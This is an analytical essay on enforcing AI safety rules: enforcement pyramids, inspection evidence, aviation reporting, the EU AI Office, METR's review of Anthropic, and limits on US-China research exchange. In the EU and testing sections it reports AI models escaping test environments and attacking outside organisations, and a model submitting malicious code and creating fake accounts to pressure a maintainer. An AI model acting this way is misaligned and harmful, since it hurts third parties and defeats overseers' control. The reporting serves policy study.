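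Suppose an inspector finds that an AI developer released a model without a legally required safety test. The inspector first explains the rule and asks the company to run the test. Many cases should end there, because the company misunderstood the rule or missed a deadline. If the company does nothing, the regulator sends a formal warning that states the next step. If the warning fails, the regulator imposes a fine. A company that still refuses loses its licence and can no longer sell the model. Once the company starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to milder measures.

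Asking for a fix before imposing a penalty helps the regulator tell honest mistakes from deliberate cheating, since a company that made an honest mistake will usually correct it when asked. Fining that company immediately would treat it like a cheat, and it might then stop volunteering information, much as some participants in the laboratory experiments returned less money under threat.

The severe penalty at the top is supposed to make the gentle steps work, because a company is more likely to listen to a polite request from an official who could eventually close it down. But the steps in between also matter. Suppose a company gains 50 by breaking a rule, and the regulator's only penalty is to withdraw its licence, which would cost the company 1,000. Closing the company would also hurt its customers and workers, so its managers think there is only a 2% chance that the regulator will do it.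 The expected penalty is 20, so they keep breaking the rule. If the regulator can also impose a fine of 100, and the managers think there is an 80% chance of that, the expected fine alone is 80 and they comply. The licence threat is still useful because it gives the company a reason to pay the fine.

### Where the pyramid fails

Persuasion requires long and friendly contact, which can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Inspectors may start to see problems as the company does, or hope to work there one day. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a place in negotiations and the right to bring cases. That would be difficult in AI, where the information may include training methods that a company wants to keep from competitors and its government wants to keep from rival governments.

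Graduated enforcement also leaves a lot to the judgement of individual officials. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of the evidence, warns of favouritism and uneven treatment when inspectors lack guidance or training. If an American developer were fined after a European one had received only a phone call for the same conduct, the US government would probably suspect protectionism.

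The top penalty, taking a model off the market, may be too drastic to use. Once hospitals and banks depend on the model, removing it would harm many people who had done nothing wrong. Companies know this, so a regulator that relies on the threat may have little more than fines to deter them.

Baldwin and Black (*Really responsive regulation*, 2008) point out that starting with persuasion can be a mistake when a breach could be catastrophic. A regulator should not start there, for example, if a developer secretly let an AI system design its own successor. Baldwin and Black also note that returning to persuasion after a heavy sanction is hard, because the sanction can sour the relationship that persuasion depends on.

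A regulator could deal with this by choosing its first response according to the danger. It could start with a phone call for late paperwork and with an order to stop for a dangerous training run. Gunningham (2023) lists seven strategies that regulators use, including responsive regulation and risk-based regulation, and notes that many of them are compatible.

### Evidence from the field

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because regulators tend to visit dangerous workplaces or ones that have just had an accident. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), comparing these workplaces with others can give highly inaccurate results even after statistical adjustment. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some inspections at random.

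Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible ones that the agency had not picked. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or the firms' survival.

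This is strong evidence that inspections backed by possible fines can change what companies do without ruining them. It doesn't show whether persuasion or punishment caused the change, because the inspectors used both. Injuries are also easy to count, and employers save money by preventing them. An AI company might gain much more by breaking a rule, and a regulator might have no comparable record of harm to check.

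In *Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?*, Gray and Scholz (1993) followed 6,842 American manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985 and found that injuries fell by 22% in the few years after an inspection that led to a penalty, which suggests that the fines mattered. However, the agency did not fine plants at random, and those it fined may have had the most room to improve.

A field experiment with the US Environmental Protection Agency compared messages sent to contractors who had to certify that they followed lead-paint safety rules. A threatening message increased compliance more than a cooperative one did, even though the agency put no extra resources into enforcement. This is evidence against starting with persuasion, at least for a simple task like getting a certificate. The experiment did not measure whether companies would reveal problems the regulator doesn't know about, which requires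 a different kind of cooperation.

Tests of the pyramid itself are rarer. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) note that few researchers had tested the whole theory, although it drew on a lot of evidence. One reason is that people read it in two ways. In the tit-for-tat reading, a regulator is gentle with companies that cooperate and tough with those that resist. In the restorative reading, it tries to get a company to accept responsibility and repair the harm, and uses coercion only if this fails. Nielsen and Parker developed separate measures for each version. Even with good measures, it is hard to tell whether gentle treatment leads to compliance, because companies that already intend to comply tend to be treated gently.

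To support the theory, Braithwaite cites a 2016 review in which Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues combined 58 studies of corporate crime. They found that mixtures of measures, such as inspections, education and penalties, reduced offending more reliably than penalties alone. This fits the pyramid, but a regulator could also use all of these measures at once, so the review provides little evidence about the order in which to use them.

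### Protected reporting in aviation

Aviation regulators have found ways to learn about mistakes that people could otherwise keep to themselves. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Pilots from another airline had narrowly avoided a crash after making the same mistake six weeks earlier, but their company had warned only its own crews.

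The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, but the protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

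Denmark provides clearer evidence that protecting people who report mistakes can increase reporting. Its air traffic controllers had reported few mistakes because they feared punishment and publicity. In 2001 parliament passed a law that protected people who reported, kept the reports confidential and made it an offence not to report. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003) records 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50.

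There was no comparison group, but so large an increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. More reports don't prove that flying became safer, and the law changed several things at once. Still, Denmark kept a penalty, but applied it to failing to report a mistake instead of to making one. An AI law could do the same by protecting a developer that promptly reports an escaped model and punishing one that conceals it. The protection would have to be narrower than an air traffic controller's, because a company may have profited from the shortcut that caused the incident.

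### The European Union's pyramid for AI

The European Union's AI Act contains something close to an enforcement pyramid. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of human control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

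The law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these don't settle its concerns. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the powers in detail:

| Step | What the Commission can do | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Discuss compliance informally | Yes |
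| Information | Demand documents about a model and its training | Yes |
| Evaluation | Test a model, appoint independent experts and ask for source code | None |
| Measures | Order changes, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | None |

The steps need not come in this order. A company that refuses to provide information or access can face a separate fine of up to 1% of turnover, or €7.5 million if that is higher. The Commission can also make a company's promises legally binding and then close the case, which lets both sides settle without a fine.

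The maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals only about eleven days of sales. If skipping a safety test let a developer release a model a month before its rivals, the extra revenue might exceed the fine. The power to keep a model off the European market is therefore important, though it is also the enforcement power that would affect European customers most.

Because the fine for withholding information is smaller, a company whose documents would prove a serious breach might rather pay 1% for withholding them than 3% for the breach. The company would be taking a risk, because the Commission could respond by testing the model itself. Still, it would be safer to make the penalty for concealment at least as large as the penalty for the breach being concealed.

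Companies also benefit from cooperating early. Many have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to follow the Act. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more, while other companies can expect more requests and must provide more detail. This could encourage openness, but signing a code is fairly weak evidence that a company will follow it.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to escalate enforcement often. It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

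### The first European cases

The Commission used its power to request information within weeks. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. An advantage of sending them so widely was that receiving one did not amount to an accusation.

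OpenAI and Anthropic soon received closer attention. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. The Commission was already talking to both companies before its powers began, as Foo reported on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

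*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but that the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Office asked for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the new questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

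*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as failures to assess risk during internal research, while lawyers whom Constantin cites think the exemption covers testing. If the lawyers are right, the EU's enforcement pyramid doesn't cover some of the most dangerous work, because a model can escape before anyone has sold it. An international agreement on AI research would need domestic laws that apply much earlier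 in a model's development.

So far the Commission has escalated roughly as Ayres and Braithwaite would advise, but some critics want it to be tougher. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask for the full range of enforcement steps, including fines and removal from the market. They also complain that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to check claims about computing power and test results.

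A heavy penalty could also set off a dispute between governments. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Most leading AI developers are American, so the US government can retaliate on their behalf. European companies that export to the United States might then suffer for an American developer's breach.

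### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have mostly tested models by agreement with the developers, so a developer can refuse or delay. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had still not let the British institute test models before release, five months after promising governments such access at a summit in Bletchley Park.

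Access later improved. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that in 2025 American testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with other tricks could take control about half of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers sent the company more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse.

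This account comes from the company, which had reason to choose a success story. Both sides wanted to find security flaws, and engineers had nothing to lose by explaining how the system worked. The arrangement would be less comfortable if a finding forced the company to delay a profitable model.

The British institute has also published results that embarrassed both a developer and itself. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a July test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left the model's internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic publicly called the model's conduct a severe form of dishonesty.

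When the US Commerce Department renamed the American centre in 2025, the department said the centre would also guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Companies may find it easier to be frank with an agency that defends their interests, but Chinese officials would have little reason to accept its word that an American company was keeping to a limit on research.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

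METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has no legal powers, carried out the most in-depth outside study of a leading developer in 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on tests, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free access to its models for the work but did not pay it.

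METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Such findings matter for any agreement that limits AI's role in designing its successors, and an outsider could hardly have reached this one from public data.

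Readers could not check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely and had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss.

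Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a description of how a company doubled its pace could help competitors do the same. But the same reason could also be used to hide something embarrassing, and only METR, whose staff saw the evidence, can tell which it is; the public can't. This is a working version of the arrangement described earlier, in which a third party sees everything and reports only the result, except that here Anthropic, the company under inspection, decided what to leave out.

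The private material differed from what the company had told the public. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's main indicators. Both versions could be true, but a reader of the public one would have inferred a smaller speedup.

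The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for faster research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The timing suggests that outside review may have had some influence, though the company didn't say so.

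In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report, writing that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access three months later, so public criticism did not end the cooperation. But METR could not have insisted on that access, and an evaluator that needs an invitation may soften its criticism without meaning to. Other companies may also be less tolerant of criticism.

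Redactions on this scale can be avoided. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Companies may find it easier to be open about a danger they share than about what makes them faster than their competitors.

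### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

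The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public record doesn't show what information was involved, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has to protect its secrets even from well-meaning staff, and an employee who gave an evaluator unapproved material might deserve dismissal. But other employees can't see the evidence either. If they aren't sure what they're allowed to share, their safest course is to tell evaluators less, even if OpenAI acted fairly.

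Clear permission to speak would help staff more than a general promise not to retaliate. A company could list in advance the subjects that staff may discuss with a named evaluator, and let someone outside management settle disputes. Anthropic's agreement with METR let the company remove secrets from the report at the end, before publication. This allows freer conversation than checking each message, provided the company trusts the evaluator to keep what it hears confidential.

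The law only partly protects people who report dangers from AI. A 2025 California law protects certain employees of AI developers who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. Private evaluators such as METR are not among the recipients it lists. The EU's AI Office has a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, but it could do little for an engineer fired by a company in San Francisco.

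### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the United States turn some of these voluntary practices into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines rules that would require the leading developers to assess the risks of their models, submit them to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

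The proposal gives the government a way to act before a company has finished a dangerous model, which the European system seems to lack. It also makes the sanctions at the top of the pyramid easier to use, because blocking one training run would hurt the developer without taking a product away from hospitals and banks. Evaluators inside the laboratory could warn the government early enough for it to start with a conversation.

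David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some merit. Anthropic already has a safety staff and experience with outside evaluators, so new duties would be less of a burden for it than for a smaller competitor. A rule that delays the release of a much stronger model could also protect the companies already selling good ones. A government short of expertise would probably hire its evaluators from the developers or use the developers' own tests.

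But the most severe powers in the outline would apply to the leading developers, including Anthropic. A company that wanted only to keep out competitors could have asked for an expensive licence and left out the power to stop its own training. A rule can also benefit both a company and the public. Whether the plan led to regulatory capture would depend on details such as who appointed the evaluators, whether they could later work for the companies they had inspected, and whether small developers doing low-risk work were exempt.

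### Would legal powers make companies more open?

Europe's dealings with Anthropic over its Mythos model suggest that enforcement powers can help regulators even before they take effect. The European Commission sought access to the model for months. Its spokesperson said publicly that it would make sure to get access if needed once its powers began in August, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic agreed in June. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model without the same public pressure. The approaching deadline may have persuaded a reluctant Anthropic, though the company could also have delayed because it wanted time to arrange secure access.

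A legal duty works best for things a regulator knows to ask for, such as a test result or a list of incidents. METR learned a good deal from interviews and from data its staff could explore with the company's help. If a frank remark in such an interview could lead to a fine, employees would probably say less, and managers might stop writing candid private reports. METR has acknowledged that disclosure rules could discourage developers from looking for risks, according to a summary on PulseAugur.

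Legal powers would probably make companies more open about the information the law specifies and more guarded about everything else. Legislators could reduce this guardedness by requiring certain tests, so that failing to run them would be a violation. They could also copy aviation by having companies report near misses to a body that can't punish anyone. The EU's AI Office both receives confidential reports and investigates companies, which is closer to the scheme that American pilots distrusted in 1975.

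The law could also change who decides what stays secret. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets rules for testing models, including rules on access for independent experts and the protection of confidential information. Under such rules, a company can argue that evidence is sensitive, but it cannot keep the evidence from the regulator by redacting a report. The public might learn no more than it did from METR, but the officials who could order a company to stop would have seen the evidence and, with enough staff, could understand it.

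## What enforcement does to researchers and scientific exchange

Scientists and engineers must work under whatever their governments and employers agree to, and they are also the people most likely to warn a foreign colleague informally about a dangerous system. An AI agreement could make such conversations easier or make them risky for the people involved. No AI agreement has tested this yet, but the United States and China have restricted scientific contact for years, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

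### Agreed rules and one-sided restrictions

Restrictions affect a project well before anyone publishes. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes the usual checks on academics who want to work with colleagues in a rival country. They have to consider whether someone could misuse their findings and whether the partner has military links. They may also have to check sanctions lists for the partner's name and find out whether the technology needs an export licence. Under American export rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague may count as exporting it, even within the United States, though most research meant for publication is exempt.

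The Trump administration has also made it harder for companies to recruit foreign researchers, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers them generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

Very few of these measures enforce anything the United States and China have agreed to. China did not agree to American limits on chip exports, for example. One exception is the two countries' Science and Technology Agreement, which they renewed in December 2024 with new terms on reciprocity, data and settling disputes. If a Chinese institute withheld data it had promised to share, Americans could appeal to a rule both governments had accepted. But the agreement covers only basic research and excludes sensitive technologies such as advanced AI. Most other restrictions are examples of what the Quincy Institute's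 *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* calls scientific nationalism, in which governments treat research as a zero-sum contest.

The United States may soon go much further. In May 2026 the White House budget office and more than 40 federal agencies proposed new conditions for federal grants, according to Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026). Scientists could not spend grant money on research, data-sharing or travel involving "covered" countries unless a law or the head of the agency allowed it, according to APS's *Comment on Office of Management and Budget proposed rule*. Covered countries include those the US government has designated as foreign adversaries, such as China. The Wolf Amendment of 2011 already restricts NASA's direct cooperation with China, but the new rule would also apply to projects that involve several countries,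 AIP notes. Grants could pay for publication only if the grant required it and the agency had approved the cost, according to NAICU's *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking*.

*How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026) reports that the proposal had drawn nearly 500,000 public comments by late July. The Washington Post analysed 50,000 of them and found that about 88% were negative, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (Global Times, 2026). People who object to a rule are more likely to comment, so this is a poor measure of opinion among scientists in general. Congress delayed the rule from October to December, and *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026) still described it as a proposal in early December.

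If the rule took effect in this form, an American professor with a federal grant might need an agency head's permission to study AI verification with Chinese colleagues. A rule aimed at China could therefore delay the research needed for an agreement with China.

### What happened after 2018

The best evidence on such restrictions comes from two American campaigns that began in 2018. In August the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asked universities to look for foreign funding their scientists had not disclosed. In November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter Chinese economic espionage. According to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*, it led to charges against about two dozen academics, most of them of Chinese origin, before it ended in February 2022. Only a small share of the initiative's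 cases involved charges of economic espionage, and many concerned researchers who had failed to report Chinese jobs or income.

The NIH campaign is hard to classify because it enforced disclosure rules that American scientists had accepted with their grants, but from China's perspective it was a unilateral US measure.

Two studies, one of scientists in each country, estimated the effects. Both compared scientists with ties to the rival country to similar scientists with ties to other foreign countries, before and after 2018.

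| | Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* | Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024), *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed group | 35,140 US life scientists who had published with colleagues in China | 23,662 researchers in China with strong ties to US co-authors |
| Comparison group | 78,086 US life scientists who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries | 17,858 researchers in China with strong ties to European co-authors |
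| Years studied | 2015–2021 | 2013–2021 |
| Number of papers | 2.1% lower | Slightly lower, but statistically uncertain |
| Citations to their papers | 10.1% lower | 13% lower |

By July 2021 the NIH investigations had involved at least 214 scientists, or about one for every 160 people in Jia and colleagues' exposed group. Even if all 214 had stopped publishing, they were too few to explain the decline, so most of it must have come from scientists the NIH never investigated.

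Interviews and surveys suggest why. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, who described losing grants, having fewer students and partners from China, and being reluctant to start new projects there. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at leading American universities. Of the scientists who had recently done research involving China, 16% had unexpectedly ended or suspended a collaboration there, most commonly to distance themselves from Chinese partners because of the China Initiative. ABC17 News reported on another survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent, many of whom had considered leaving the United States or no longer applying for federal grants.

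Established relationships held up better than new ones. In Aghion and colleagues' study, Chinese researchers' chance of publishing with a new American co-author fell by 1.8 percentage points from about 24.5%, while their chance of publishing with a long-standing American co-author rose by 1.5 points. They found enough partners in other countries to replace the lost American ones, but the replacements had weaker publication records. New collaborations seem to be the easiest to prevent, which is a good reason to set up exchanges between AI researchers before a crisis.

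The drop in citations may overstate the damage to American science. A 2024 study covered by the South China Morning Post found that Chinese scientists had sharply reduced their citations of American work. American scientists with Chinese ties may have lost some citations for that reason, not because their research got worse. This explains the fall on the Chinese side less well, because other Chinese authors also cited the affected researchers less. The pandemic is another possible cause, but Jia and colleagues found that the decline began in 2019.

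Neither study measured any benefit from the investigations, so the two studies can't rule out that the investigations deterred the theft of valuable research. They do show that the investigations harmed many people who had done nothing wrong, as well as both countries.

The damage to goodwill also outlasted the measures. *Pandora's Box* reports that in 2024 the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had made Asian researchers feel targeted and said the agency was working with universities "to repair our relationships". In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, said people still worried about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

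### Joint research on AI

Studies of AI research seem to disagree about whether American and Chinese scientists work together less closely than they used to. Stanford HAI counted 9,660 joint US-Chinese AI papers in 2021, about five times as many as in 2010 and far more than for any other pair of countries. But AI research was growing quickly everywhere, so a rising count is weak evidence of how closely the two countries' scientists work together.

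*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) accounts for differences in how much countries collaborate overall by comparing the number of joint papers with the number expected if countries chose foreign partners at random. In 2021, France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia. Those papers made up about 5% of Italy's joint work but almost 15% of Tunisia's, so France's tie with Tunisia was stronger than the count suggests.

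By this measure, the United States and China worked together less than expected between 2000 and 2021, and the gap grew even as their joint papers increased. The trend began long before 2018, so the investigations can't be its only cause. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in 1.4 million AI publications. International collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, then split into two camps from 2022 to 2025. Zhang told The Wire China that the partnership between the United States and China peaked in 2019.

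Gallo and colleagues name France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel as countries that have moved closer to both sides. Scientists there could keep some exchange going if direct contact became too risky, and they might be acceptable to both sides as hosts for joint work.

### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 a mistake in a conference handbook was enough to alarm researchers. NeurIPS, one of the most important machine learning conferences, is run by a San Diego foundation that must obey US sanctions. On 23 March the organisers published a handbook that linked to a broad government database of sanctioned organisations, including Huawei and other Chinese technology companies. The handbook implied that NeurIPS would not review papers from any of them. At the previous conference, Chinese researchers had presented more papers than Americans for the first time.

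The organisers reversed the policy four days later. NeurIPS (2026) said that the database covered far more than the foundation was legally required to enforce, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and apologised. According to The Wire China, the restriction was meant to apply only to a list of drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

By then Chinese scientific bodies had called for a boycott and withdrawn travel funding. The China Association for Science and Technology kept its position after the apology and said it would not count papers at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when it assessed scientists. One Chinese researcher who had helped run earlier conferences said many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared for their careers. Some researchers elsewhere also objected. The Transmitter reports that some people have suggested the foundation should leave US jurisdiction.

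The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, and it is not yet clear how much the boycott reduced Chinese participation. The dispute still illustrates two problems for an AI agreement. Organisations that fear breaking sanctions may enforce more than the law requires, and a rival government can't easily tell such caution from government policy. Retaliation may also hurt people it wasn't aimed at. The boycott deprived the organisers of some papers and reviewers, but it probably did more harm to the Chinese scientists who lost funding and recognition.

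If the two governments had agreed on a rule about who could take part, China could have pointed out that the handbook went beyond it, and the organisers' correction might have ended the matter. Because the sanctions were one-sided, Chinese scientists had no assurance that the next change would also be a mistake. This reading is plausible, but it rests on a single case. The measured effects above also come from one-sided restrictions, so nobody knows how much less harm agreed restrictions would do.

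### When rival scientists worked together

During the Cold War, scientists from both sides helped prepare arms control while their governments were still hostile to each other. At a 1962 Pugwash conference, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed automatic instruments to detect underground nuclear tests. Khrushchev's government took up the idea, but this did not settle the argument over how many inspections to allow.

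In 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install American seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The scientists shared recordings of earthquakes and other vibrations, but had to switch off the instruments when the Soviet Union resumed testing. In 1988 the two governments ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The treaty rules that followed let the host block signals that might reveal a weapon's design. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control progress.

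Cooperation became much closer after the Soviet Union collapsed. The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites in 1992, and their scientists began joint experiments on strong magnetic fields. The laboratories later worked together to protect nuclear material from theft. Both sides kept their weapon designs secret throughout. Most of this cooperation ended in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, but it had lasted about twenty years and survived several earlier disputes.

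AI researchers would find this example hard to copy. The Russian laboratories were short of money, and US officials feared that their scientists might sell what they knew, so both sides had urgent reasons to cooperate. Both countries also already knew how to build nuclear weapons, whereas an AI developer could lose its lead through a few careless remarks about how it trains its models.

Some sharing is still possible when one side is ahead. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries benefited from preventing accidents, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

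American and Chinese researchers already do some work of this kind on AI. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have worked with colleagues in China more often than with those in any other foreign country, though most American safety papers have no foreign authors. Scientists from both countries have proposed joint work on verification at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings. In their November 2026 US-Chinese paper on verification, Shih and colleagues also consider how the countries could develop methods that both would trust. None of this seems to have required either side to share unreleased models or chip designs.

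### Which safety topics rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about any joint safety project. Would it make the most advanced AI systems more capable? Would it help the rival catch up or pull ahead? Would it expose sensitive information about other technology, such as weaknesses in a power grid? And would it give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software? They apply these questions to four areas of research:

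| Area | Main danger | How partners could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Revealing details of chips and data centres, or hidden back doors | Develop the tools publicly and pay outsiders to find flaws |
| Shared rules and good practice | One side shapes the standards to suit itself | Keep to settled knowledge and avoid security details |
| Shared computers and software | A partner uses them to build dangerous systems, or tampers with them | Begin with general testing software |
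| Tests of AI models | Revealing how to get more out of a model, or how to attack a country | Begin with less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers |

They consider the first two areas easier than the others. A method for proving how many chips a training run used, for example, does little to improve the resulting model. Tests are riskier because a tester often tries to find the most that a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers. A safety tester could use that finding, but so could a developer trying to build a stronger system.

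The risk of a joint project depends more on its details than on its research area. Verification could be among the riskiest topics if the partners had to study the inner workings of each other's best chips, whereas a test for false statements could be nearly harmless. The partners can also choose how closely to work together. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which the parties do a project jointly, from coordination, in which they pursue the same goal separately. For example, two laboratories could coordinate by agreeing on what a test should measure and then each testing its own models in private.

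The four questions concern only risk, and the paper does not try to compare the benefits. The safest topic may therefore be one that neither government cares about much. Common standards for reporting AI accidents look like a good compromise. Bucknall and colleagues suggest agreeing on what counts as an incident, how serious it has to be and who should be told. The US-China incident channel has left much the same questions open, and scientists could work on them without showing each other a model.

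### If the agreement restricts research itself

Agreements are hardest on scientists when they ban certain kinds of research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a ban on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superintelligence could cause human extinction. The agreement would limit training runs. Because better algorithms could get round those limits, it would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Officials would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

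Such checks would have to focus on people more than machines. Officials would probably begin with the staff who design training methods at the leading companies. But a university group or someone working alone could also find a better algorithm, so the number of people under observation might keep growing. Relying on whistleblowers would mean asking colleagues to report each other. That may be necessary, but it could discourage the casual conversations in which researchers admit that something has gone wrong.

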